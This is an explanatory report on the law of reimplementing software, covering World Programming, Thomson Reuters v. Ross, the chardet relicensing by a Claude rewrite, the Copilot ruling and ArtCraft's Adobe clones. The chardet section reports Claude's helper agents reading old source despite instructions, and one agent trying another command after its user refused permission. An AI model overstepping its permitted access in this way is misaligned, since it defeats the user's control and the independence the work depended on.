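European and American courts reached much the same result on copyright in the program, but for different reasons. The Court of Justice reasoned that protecting functions would let one company monopolise ideas, though it left open whether a language or file format might be protected as a work in its own right. The American case was decided on filtration, which separates protected material from unprotected material. World Programming showed that much of the claimed material was unprotected, and SAS did not identify what remained protected.

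American courts held World Programming liable because of the Learning Edition's licence, which prohibited reverse engineering and any use for production. World Programming argued that "reverse engineering" meant recovering source code. The Fourth Circuit, which covers SAS's home state of North Carolina, gave the words their ordinary, wider meaning, which included studying a running program to build a competitor. A jury had also found that World Programming obtained the software by fraud, because it accepted terms it did not intend to keep. The jury set damages at $26.4 million, which were tripled under state law on unfair trade practices.

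In England, the same licence terms were void to the extent that they blocked the study the directive allows. The High Court later refused to enforce the American judgment, partly to protect that right to study and partly because a 1980 British statute bars the collection of multiplied damages. In 2020, however, the Fourth Circuit upheld an order barring World Programming from licensing its product to new customers in the United States until it had paid SAS the damages.

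### Trade secrets and licences

A vendor that keeps its source code confidential can usually claim it as a trade secret. Trade secret law protects against theft, bribery and broken promises of confidentiality, but not against someone who works the secret out from the product. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one lawfully in their possession if no valid duty restricts them from doing so.

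How the person got the product therefore matters a great deal. They can buy a copy, but they can't work from leaked source code. Automated collection may be improper even when the public has access. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request them one at a time. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that taking so much of the underlying database in this way could be improper, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that it was. An agent that sends a few thousand inputs to a program on its own computer is much safer legally than one that extracts most of the data behind a rival's online service.

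American courts have often enforced licences that forbid reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld such a ban in a standard licence packaged with the software, even though copyright law alone might have allowed the reverse engineering as fair use. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), the Eighth Circuit enforced another against volunteers who had built a free substitute for the online game service Battle.net. But in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a ban that rested on a Louisiana statute, because the statute conflicted with federal copyright law.

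A licence agreement binds only those who accept it. A programmer who works from a specification and never installs the original has usually not accepted it, but the company that bought the copy and ordered the work generally has. Laws against breaking technical locks can also forbid work that copyright and the licence allow.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for the first time on whether copying material to train an AI system is fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from public court opinions and generated no text.

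To train the system, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and most of the "great" passages were ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes for which copying was beyond reasonable dispute. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

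Ross relied on the software decisions, arguing that its copying, like Accolade's, was an intermediate step that never reached the customer. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the judges challenged this at the June hearing. Accolade and Connectix had to copy the code to reach its functional parts because people cannot read a binary directly, whereas Ross's staff could have read the public opinions. Ross replied that the law required only a legitimate purpose, not strict necessity, and pointed to the time pressure on a start-up.

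The court sided with Thomson Reuters. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Both products helped lawyers find relevant law, so the court considered the use minimally transformative at best. Ross had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not sway the court. The second fair-use factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual, but the other three went against it.

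The ruling does not further restrict copying a program's behaviour, because the headnotes were protected text and the rules an outsider learns by running `redate` are not. The ruling matters more for agents that decompile the binary. *Sega* depended on there being no other way to learn how the console worked. A vendor could now point out that an agent rebuilt gotree almost perfectly without reading its code, and argue that decompilation is often easier but not necessary. The rebuilder could answer that testing misses rules like the one for 1752, and that *Connectix* did not require engineers to choose the method that made the fewest copies. The argument that decompilation is necessary is strongest for protocols and file formats that nobody can work out from outside.

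Courts have also not settled how much competition with the original product weakens a fair use defence. Connectix won although its product competed with Sony's, partly because it brought the games to a new kind of machine. Like Ross's search engine, a rebuilt program that does the same job on the same computers has a weaker claim to be transformative. This matters only if the maker copied protected code along the way, because copying function alone is not infringement.

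According to Brinsa, Ross tried to access Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this broke the terms of service, and one employee posed as a solo practitioner. The court said this counted against Ross, if good faith matters to fair use at all. A company that sends an agent to study a rival's online service under a false name would face the same problem, as well as any claim for breach of contract.

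Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a way of expressing an idea when there are few other ways to express it. This matters for software because the filtration step in *Altai* depends on the same doctrine. If other courts applied merger more sparingly to code, copyright would protect more of each program.

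Unlike the models behind coding agents, Ross's system did not write new text. The decision therefore does not settle whether a company may train a generative model on other people's source code and use it to write competing programs. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that the court's reasoning will also apply to generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test this argument almost immediately.

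## chardet: an AI rewrite used to change an open-source licence

No court has yet ruled on whether an AI agent's rewrite of a program infringes the original's copyright. The question came up in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that guesses the encoding of a piece of text. Computers store text as numbers, and the same number can stand for different characters in different encodings. For example, 233 means "é" in a common Western European encoding and "й" in a Russian one. A plain text file doesn't have to state its encoding, so chardet infers it from patterns in the numbers.

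Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating a detector from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, into Python. He released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence for libraries. A commercial program may use an LGPL library without becoming open source, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must do so under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012.

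Blanchard had long wanted a permissive licence, which lets people reuse code with few conditions. In 2015 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with Python, but chardet's LGPL licence ruled it out. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that in 2021 Blanchard still saw no way to change the licence, because the original code was LGPL.

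### Five days with Claude

On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Claude had rewritten the library in five days. The new version kept the old name and interface (the functions that other programs call), so existing programs could switch to it without changes. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

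Blanchard's post *Everything Claude Saw* describes the rewrite, which began with a list of requirements typed on a phone. The new version had to keep the name and interface, use no LGPL code, run fast and score well on chardet's test data. Blanchard used Claude to turn the list into a design document, which is public. Claude then wrote the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the existing chardet. Blanchard estimates that doing the same work alone would have taken months. Blanchard also hoped that having Claude write the code would keep out habits formed over a decade with the old version.

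Version 7.0.0 is 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 and more accurate on the test files. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the 41 is for a compiled version, and the gain in ordinary Python is 28 times. Version 6.0.0 was also unusually slow. It processed 11 files per second, compared with 55 for the earlier version 5.2.0, so the new version is only about $41 \times 11 / 55 \approx 8$ times as fast as 5.2.0.

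### What Claude read

Blanchard at first told Pilgrim that the rewrite had started with no access to the old source code. But Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, noticed that the published plan referred to one of the old files. Blanchard later went through the transcripts and listed every time Claude had read old code:

| Date | What Claude read | Who decided to read it | What Claude took from it |
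|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | the period each encoding belongs to |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | which languages use each encoding, and substitutes for missing characters |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two old releases | Claude, while preparing a speed comparison | names and settings of public functions |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` | Claude's helper agents | a default threshold, a table of renamed encodings, public names |

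The log shows that Claude never opened the files that do the detecting, which supports Blanchard on the most important point. But Blanchard's summary, that helper agents read old code "despite my instructions", is too generous, because Blanchard personally asked for three of the old files, on the grounds of having written nearly everything in them.

The most serious exposure came on 27 February, when helper agents fetched all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` to learn how four old settings behaved. That file contains parts of Mozilla's original design, including how the program passes text to its detectors and compares their confidence. Blanchard admits that this was the kind of exposure the process was supposed to prevent. But Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, so reading the file cannot have shaped the engine's first version.

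As in ProgramBench's open-internet runs, telling agents not to look at the original was not enough. On the first day of the chardet rewrite, a helper agent tried to search the old code on Blanchard's computer, then tried another command when Blanchard refused permission. The searches stopped only when Blanchard moved the new project to a folder away from the old one. Anyone who needs to prove that an agent worked independently would do better to keep the original off the machine and block the internet.

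### What similarity scores can prove

Blanchard compared the old and new versions with three tools. The first, JPlag, is a plagiarism detector that reduces code to a sequence of tokens, ignoring layout and the names of variables. If two programs have $A$ and $B$ tokens and $m$ of them match, then

$$\text{average similarity} = \frac{2m}{A+B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{maximum similarity} = \frac{m}{\min(A,B)}.$$

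The code similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 averaged 0.04%, with a maximum of 1.30%. Only 47 tokens matched. They were in import lists, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble unrelated code.

The 0.04% figure means very little because version 6.0.0 contains about 283,000 lines of automatically generated code, which makes $A+B$ so large that almost any overlap looks tiny. In Blanchard's own figures, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.3%, even though the detection code carried over unchanged and the maximum is 80%. The maximum is the better guide, and 1.30% is still very low.

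Copydetect, which compares files by their "fingerprints", found a 59% match, but only in a three-line start-up file of a kind most Python packages have. A 10% match between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement is more interesting, because both count zero bytes to recognise one family of encodings and both contain a table that treats certain encodings as equivalent. Blanchard argues that anyone could arrive at these independently. That is probably true, but Claude had read the old file and, according to the log, took a table of renamed encodings, among other things. The better defence is that such a table records facts, which copyright does not protect.

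The third tool, `git blame`, shows who last committed a change to each line. It attributes 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 to Pilgrim and none of version 7.0.0. It attributes all 3,931 lines of the new version to Blanchard, although Claude wrote them. It would give the same result if someone had paraphrased Pilgrim's code line by line.

Together, the tools' results make it very unlikely that Claude copied long passages, even with the names changed. The tools are much worse at detecting copied structure. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity score would be low, but most people would still consider the translation a derivative of the original. A model could also rewrite code in a new style to lower the score. The *Altai* test covers this kind of copying because it compares programs at several levels of abstraction.

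The design of the new version is therefore better evidence than the scores. The old chardet fed text to dozens of detectors at once, each of which kept a running confidence estimate. The new one passes the text through 12 steps, each of which either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. Blanchard also points out that detectors from Google, IBM and Mozilla's later Firefox team use many of the same techniques. A court could infer that the techniques follow from the problem itself, much as the judge in *NEC v. Intel* did with microcode. IBM's detector is weaker support than the others because it drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

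Blanchard is not a neutral source, but anyone can check the transcripts and both versions of the code. In March, Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, commented that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one.

### Exposure, training and the name

Pilgrim argues mainly that calling the new version a complete rewrite changes nothing, because the maintainers knew the old code well. Pilgrim adds that using "a fancy code generator" gives them no extra rights. Blanchard accepts that the rewrite was not done in a clean room, but replies that a clean room is only a way to make sure the new work is independent.

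Blanchard has the stronger legal argument. Long exposure to the original code proves access, but infringement also requires that the copy contain protected expression. The LGPL doesn't change this, since its conditions apply only if version 7.0.0 is a copy or derivative of the earlier versions. If exposure were enough, a volunteer who maintained an LGPL library could never write a similar program under another licence. Meeker, a lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Fontana's view is probably right under copyright law.

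Claude's training is a harder problem. Blanchard asked the model to describe chardet from memory. It explained the main components in detail, including how particular bytes move through the old detectors, but it left out several detectors, got a formula wrong and invented names for things that are unnamed in the code. Claude had evidently learned the design well but could not reliably recite the source.

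Meeker suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new code. But a model that has been exposed to the original program isn't neutral, and in the chardet rewrite both Blanchard and Claude had been. The same problem will affect almost any popular open-source library, but not a closed product whose source code has never leaked. In either case, the similarity of the finished code matters more than the process.

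Reusing the interface and tests adds little to Pilgrim's case. *Google v. Oracle* is a good precedent for reusing an interface, and existing programs need the same interface to keep working. The test data consists of texts with known encodings, from which Claude could learn the right answers but not how the old code found them.

Most of the anger was about the name. In ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric argues that independent code deserves an independent name, and that Blanchard kept the old one because people trusted it. Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the dispute, but argues that keeping the old one let existing users get the faster version automatically. Chardet is downloaded over 130 million times a month. Blanchard doesn't address the fact that these users also got the disputed licence automatically.

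Meeker treats the name as a matter of trademark, which concerns who is responsible for a product and how good it is. By 2026, after maintaining chardet for twelve years, Blanchard may have been as responsible for it as anyone. The complaint about the name is reasonable, but it mainly concerns how a maintainer should treat users and an original author, and it doesn't show that the new code infringes the old.

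### Who owns AI-written code

Even if version 7.0.0 doesn't infringe, Blanchard may not own it. According to *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (tuananh, 2026), the MIT licence violates the LGPL if the new code is a derivative of the old. If the code is instead a new work that a machine created, it may belong to nobody, and the MIT licence would then have nothing to cover.

American copyright law requires a human author. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A person can still own the parts they wrote and their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI output. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system cannot be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, the day chardet 7.0.0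 came out. Thaler had named the AI as the sole author of a picture, so the ruling doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough for copyright.

Blanchard had a large part in the rewrite, choosing the requirements, directing the design and reviewing the results. But copyright doesn't protect ideas, such as the choice of a faster method. Blanchard probably owns the copyright in any parts of the design document that Blanchard wrote by hand, while the claim to the code is uncertain.

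In a discussion that Beasley (2026) started on Fedora's legal mailing list, Fontana questioned the use of the MIT licence on code that was almost entirely AI-generated. On 24 March, the project switched all 7.x releases to the 0BSD licence (chardet, 2026). The MIT licence requires people to keep the copyright notice, but 0BSD requires nothing, so it hardly matters whether anyone owns the copyright in the code.

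Copyleft projects can't solve the problem this way, because copyleft uses copyright to make people share their changes. A project can't impose that condition on code that nobody owns. If a copyleft project accepts large amounts of AI-written code, its licence may therefore cover less and less of the program.

Soon after the chardet rewrite, a developer used another model, Kimi K2.5, to translate version 7.0.0 into Rust, then asked in the forum thread *Python 'Chardet' Package Replaced With LLM-Generated Clone, Re-Licensed* which licence the result could have. PyPI's *chardet-rust* page lists a Rust version under the LGPL. If neither Claude's code nor the translation has an owner, that licence may have no legal force.

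Companies face the same uncertainty about their own products. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in valuable projects, and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a weak substitute for copyright in software they sell, since rivals may reverse-engineer it.

### The GitHub Copilot ruling

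On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Sega* and *Connectix*, ruled in a case about AI tools trained on open-source code. Programmers had sued the code-hosting site GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public GitHub code. Their complaint includes examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word but without the author's name, copyright notice or licence.

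The programmers relied on a section of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits removing or altering such information. Damages can range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a successful claim covering many programmers could have cost the companies a great deal. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question on appeal was whether the section applies only to identical copies.

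In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the court upheld the dismissal of the claim based on the meaning of "remove or alter". Miller (2026), writing for the court, explained that Copilot does not remove anything because it creates new works that never contained the information. On this reasoning, leaving out the notice does not by itself violate the section, even if the copy is nearly exact.

The ruling left most of the larger questions open. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the information from the code before training, but the court refused to consider this because they had not properly raised it. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Two breach-of-contract claims are still before the lower court, including the question of whether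 the companies honoured the open-source licences. Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision acknowledges that generating code may still infringe copyright.

The decision would probably defeat a claim that Claude had removed Pilgrim's copyright notices. It would not help Blanchard if someone found protected expression from the old chardet in the new one. It also does not settle whether Anthropic was entitled to train Claude on chardet.

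### Malus and the future of copyleft

If Blanchard's method is legal, people can use it to escape the licence terms of other copyleft projects. In early 2026, developers Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan launched the website Malus to draw attention to this threat. For a fee, it offers to rebuild any open-source package so the customer no longer has to follow the licence. One group of AI agents reads the public documentation and writes a specification, and a separate group writes new code from it. The sales pitch is satire, but the service takes real payments and delivers code.

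In principle, this procedure is stricter than Blanchard's, since the agents aren't supposed to see the source code. But separating the agents does not remove what they learned in training. Agents with only the documentation also lack the running copy that ProgramBench's agents could consult, so they would probably miss more of the software's behaviour, especially in a large package.

Meeker thinks copyleft is already in slow decline and doubts that AI rewrites will end it suddenly. A company that rewrites a library only to avoid its licence has to maintain the new version itself, which usually costs more than complying, and others may not trust it. These are good reasons not to rewrite a large, changing program, but they apply less to chardet, whose maintainer kept the name and users. AI may also reduce the cost of maintenance, though every private rewrite still needs its own security fixes.

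Blanchard admits that easy rewriting weakens copyleft as a way to enforce sharing, but notes that the method is much older than AI. The free software movement began by rewriting Unix, a commercial operating system. Rewriting can make proprietary programs open as well as open programs proprietary. Corbet therefore expects a threat to software licensing in general, and suggests that the end of copyleft might, ironically, serve its real goal of ending copyright.

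### Projects that depend on chardet

Other projects immediately had to decide whether to accept the new version. Beasley, who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, saw no urgency because Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while. The Yocto Project, which provides tools for building Linux for devices, restricted its update checks to version 6 in May. In July it rejected a contributor's proposal to move to version 7.4.3 (Anavi, 2026, *python3-chardet*). A Yocto developer noted in that discussion that Fedora and Debian, another Linux distribution, were also avoiding version 7.

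Some projects dropped chardet altogether. *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* describes how Feldroy removed it from binaryornot, a tool that tells text files from other files. This also removed it from Cookiecutter, a popular tool for starting new software projects, which depends on binaryornot. Feldroy found both sides' arguments reasonable but didn't want users to worry about licences. The replacement, a small classifier generated with machine-learning software, had mistakes that took further releases to fix.

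Each of these choices carries some technical risk. The new chardet has had bugs, including a crash that a malformed web page could trigger. Version 7.4.3 fixed that crash. Projects that stay on version 6 avoid the legal uncertainty but miss later work, such as the August release of version 7.6.0, which has retrained models and corrections for several kinds of misidentified text.

Nobody appears to have taken the dispute to court. Corbet predicted in March that the licence change would stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and the project continues to publish new versions under 0BSD. The change may not get chardet into Python's standard library. Meeker points out that the Python Software Foundation, according to its published guidance, accepts contributions under only two licences, neither of which is MIT or 0BSD, though such permissive terms would probably not be an obstacle.

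## ArtCraft: free copies of Adobe's applications

Chardet's source code was public, but Adobe keeps the code of its applications secret. On 3 October 2026 Brandon Thomas, chief executive of the company ArtCraft, announced free counterparts of seven of them:

| ArtCraft | Adobe | Use |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | editing images |
| LightCraft | Lightroom | sorting and developing photographs |
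| VectorCraft | Illustrator | drawing with scalable lines and shapes |
| FilmCraft | Premiere Pro | editing video |
| EffectCraft | After Effects | animation and visual effects |
| DesignCraft | InDesign | laying out pages |
| PdfCraft | Acrobat Pro | working with PDF documents |

Thomas built the applications with Claude Opus 5.5 in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The applications carry the permissive MIT and Apache licences. TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that Thomas has worked in the software industry for 15 years and used Rust for about ten of them, so the project does not show what a beginner could do.

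The speed attracted much of the attention. Guadamuz points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only on 22 September. If Thomas did all the work with that model, the seven applications took at most 11 days. Guadamuz adds that outsiders don't know how much of the code Claude generated and how much Thomas guided it.

### The one-month forecast

Thomas at first promised "100% parity within a month", meaning that the copies would do everything Adobe's applications do. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, Thomas said more cautiously that 99% parity would take months rather than years. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* quotes Thomas calling the applications "super early alpha", meaning rough test versions, and offering to pay people who helped.

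InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas also described the clones as "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap put it at 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours left before full parity. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) applies the 45% figure to PhotoCraft alone. The hours may also cover only PhotoCraft, in which case the whole suite would need far more.

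If the estimate is right, the remaining work is cheap. A month has about 720 hours, so the number of agents needed to finish within one, working around the clock, is between

$$\frac{2300}{720} \approx 3.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4100}{720} \approx 5.7.$$

The gotree run on MirrorCode cost about $18 an hour. At that rate the work would cost between $41,000 and $74,000, although Thomas uses a different model, so the actual cost could differ a lot. A company could easily afford this, so a shortage of agents would not explain a delay.

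The estimate itself is doubtful because it can only cover the work that the developers know about, and many faults in a program this large appear only when people use it. According to Popular AI, the project's earlier assessments stressed how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft had. After users reported problems, the developers began to assess readiness for real work separately, and that score was much lower.

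The month ended in early November, and on 12 November Rao (2026), in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*, still described the tools as being in development. Meanwhile, ArtCraft had expanded into other software. Harper (2026), in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*, reported on 13 October that it was moving into office software, and its catalogue also came to include audio and engineering-design applications. gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026) describes the Photoshop copy as a proof of concept for Thomas's larger aim to rebuild basic software and internet infrastructure.

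### Why a feature list can mislead

A copy can have every command in Photoshop's menus and still produce different pictures. Photoshop builds an image from layers, and each layer has a blend mode that determines how it mixes with what lies beneath. One mode is called Soft Light. Let $a$ be the brightness of the lower layer and $b$ that of the upper one, both from 0 to 1. When $b$ is at least 0.5, two formulas in common use are

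$$2a(1-b) + \sqrt{a}\,(2b-1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2ab + a^2(1-2b).$$

Programmers usually attribute the first formula to Photoshop. With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$, the first formula gives 0.375 and the second about 0.344, or 96 and 88 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A program using the second formula would have a working Soft Light command, but a client's picture would come out slightly too dark.

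This example is an illustration, not a reported fault in PhotoCraft. Adobe publishes a specification of Photoshop's PSD file format, which PhotoCraft uses. The specification describes how a file records that a layer uses Soft Light, but not how to calculate the result. An agent with a running copy of Photoshop could work out the formula by measuring pixels, but it would then have to do the same for hundreds of other commands and for combinations of them.

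ArtCraft advertises 16 kinds of adjustment layer and more than 70 filters on its *PhotoCraft* page. It also claims that 134 of 135 real PSD files come out identical, byte for byte, after PhotoCraft opens and saves them. Preserving files this way helps avoid damaging a customer's work. But a program could pass the test by storing the parts of a file it doesn't understand and writing them back unchanged, so the result doesn't show that PhotoCraft can display or edit everything in those files.

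Popular AI's reviewers found that PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals was its handling of PSD files, especially those with complex Adobe-specific structures. They could use PhotoCraft for basic and moderate editing, and considered VectorCraft one of the strongest applications. EffectCraft and DesignCraft had many familiar commands but still failed at central professional tasks. Across the suite, simple jobs often went surprisingly well, but demanding ones exposed bugs and delays. The reviewers concluded that the suite was not yet ready for most professionals.

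Other testers had similar experiences. Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, could not import raw photographs, the unprocessed files from a camera, into LightCraft and had to edit compressed versions instead. This is a serious gap because developing raw photographs is one of the main reasons to use Lightroom. The design magazine Creative Bloq reported "some big problems" in the headline of its article, *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*.

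These are early reviews of software that changes quickly. Several of the applications had new releases on 12 October alone, so individual faults may already be fixed. The general difficulty of matching Adobe's behaviour will last longer, because ArtCraft's agents have no equivalent of MirrorCode's tests, and someone has to discover each difference before an agent can fix it.

### Are the downloads safe?

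Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* reports that online commenters warned about the safety and quality of the downloads. Nobody appears to have reported malicious code in them. Anyone can inspect the published source code, but most people download a finished program and have to trust that ArtCraft built it from that code.

A well-meaning developer can still publish an unsafe program. Image editors and PDF readers open files from strangers, and an attacker can design a file to exploit a mistake in the code that reads it. Rust prevents some of the most dangerous such mistakes, but not errors in a program's logic. Popular AI advises testing the applications on copies of real projects before cancelling an Adobe subscription. This protects against ordinary bugs, but not against a malicious file.

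### Function, files and screens

Under the *Altai* test, copyright does not stop ArtCraft from offering the same functions as Adobe. Adobe would also have a weak claim over the PSD format, because other programs need it to exchange files and Adobe has published the specification.

The screen layout carries more risk, since ArtCraft copied it on purpose. ArtCraft's product page advertises PhotoCraft as "familiar by design", with the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools that users already know. *Lotus v. Borland* favours ArtCraft on the menus. In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), Apple claimed that Windows copied the look of the Macintosh. The Ninth Circuit set aside the licensed and unprotectable elements and held that only virtually identical copying of the whole would infringe. Adobe would face the same high standard in California if most of Photoshop's layout is functional.

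In a 2010 case brought by a Czech software association, the EU's Court of Justice held that a graphical interface is not protected as a computer program but may be protected as an ordinary creative work, except for elements dictated by their function. Adobe can therefore defend its icons and illustrations more easily than the position of a toolbar. ArtCraft says it copied none of Adobe's artwork.

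A clean room doesn't help with any of this, because everyone who has used Photoshop has seen its screen.

### Trade marks, patents and licence terms

ArtCraft may generally use the name "Photoshop" to explain what PhotoCraft replaces, provided customers don't think that Adobe made or approved PhotoCraft. European rules on comparative advertising also forbid traders to present a product as an imitation or replica of a trade-marked one, so Thomas's word, "replacements", is safer in Europe than "clones", which journalists prefer.

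Patents are a greater danger, even to software written independently. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, recommends that software makers consider patents because they can protect what code does. Patents normally expire 20 years after filing, so Photoshop's older features, such as the layers it introduced in 1994, should be free to copy, but some newer tools may not be. An agent can reproduce a tool's behaviour without any sign that the method is patented, so ArtCraft would need a separate patent search for each important feature. A patent owner can also sue users, although suing individual designers would be expensive and unpopular.

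Whether Adobe's licence terms apply depends on who accepted them. Adobe's cancellation fees helped motivate the project, which suggests that Thomas or a colleague had been a subscriber. If so, and if the licence banned reverse engineering, the American ruling against World Programming would be an unfavourable precedent for the project in the United States, though not in Europe.

If Claude wrote most of the code, ArtCraft may have little copyright of its own to enforce. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes people threatening to copy AI-made works for this reason. This hardly matters for ArtCraft, because its licences already let anyone, including Adobe, reuse the code.

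### What ArtCraft would have to prove

ArtCraft describes its applications as clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and observation of Adobe's software. Guadamuz notes that nobody has established whether this description would stand up to scrutiny.

In *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a March email to the Linux kernel mailing list, Anvin (2026) writes that a clean room's second team must be certified never to have seen the original code, and that all communication between the two teams must be auditable. Nobody has reported that ArtCraft had two teams. But if nobody on the project, human or AI, ever read Adobe's code, there was nothing to keep from a second team. Such work would be more accurately called "black-box reimplementation" than "clean room", and would be at least as safe legally.

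ArtCraft would then have to show that nobody decompiled Adobe's programs. This is hard to prove without complete records, because an agent on a computer with Photoshop installed can open its program files. Agents may do this unasked, as they did with chardet. Useful evidence from ArtCraft would include:

- full transcripts of the agents' work, with every command they ran;
- a list of the documents and sample files they used;
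- proof that the machines on which they wrote code had no Adobe software;
- the test results or notes behind each copied behaviour.

Reed Smith, a law firm, likewise advises companies that use AI for clean-room work to design and document the process carefully.

Transcripts would not show what Claude had learned in training. Tso (2026), replying to the same email discussion, points out that researchers extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from an earlier Claude model. The source code of modern Photoshop is secret, but the models were very probably trained on the code of GIMP and Krita, two open-source image editors under copyleft licences. If Claude reproduced parts of those programs, ArtCraft could not simply relicense them under MIT or Apache terms. A sensible check would be to compare PhotoCraft's code with that of GIMP and Krita, which outsiders can do without help from ArtCraft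 or Adobe.

### No lawsuit so far

As of early December 2026, Adobe does not appear to have sued ArtCraft or responded publicly to the applications. Walled Culture predicted in November that copying the functions and familiar interfaces of Adobe and Microsoft was "bound to face legal challenges", but named no case. Adobe may see little reason to hurry while the copies are unsuitable for most professionals. A lawsuit would also give ArtCraft free publicity and renew attention to Adobe's embarrassing dispute over cancellation fees. Adobe denied wrongdoing but agreed in March 2026 to a $150 million settlement with the US government, which had accused it of hiding those fees.

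Access to the original was clearer in an earlier incident. *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* describes how Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 31 March. Within hours, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of it in Python. Anthropic sent takedown notices against direct copies of the leaked code but chose not to challenge the rewrite, so whether the rewrite was lawful remains untested.

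### What subscribers pay for

Thomas declared that "software is over", and Rao suggests that subscription software may soon disappear. In *L'Attaque des clones*, Krim (2026) imagines a state using an AI clean room to rebuild all the software it needs, including products it has bought that work badly. As evidence, Krim claims that ArtCraft has already redone Adobe's suite feature by feature, but this overstates what ArtCraft has achieved.

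Free alternatives to Photoshop aren't new either. GIMP dates from the 1990s, and Affinity, a professional design suite, became free in 2025, yet Adobe still sells subscriptions. Rao points out that many of the alternatives take time to learn because their layouts and workflows differ from Adobe's. ArtCraft copies Adobe's interface, so Adobe users have less to learn, and this may be its most important commercial advantage. Linux users have another reason to try it, because Adobe's main desktop applications don't run on Linux.

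Professionals who switch still have to exchange files with clients, printers and colleagues who use Adobe, and one file that opens wrongly can ruin a job. Adobe's Creative Cloud Pro plan costs A$1,019.88 a year in Australia, or about A$85 a month. A designer who spends a day repairing a client's file could easily lose more than a month's subscription. Hobbyists have less at stake and seem more likely to leave first.

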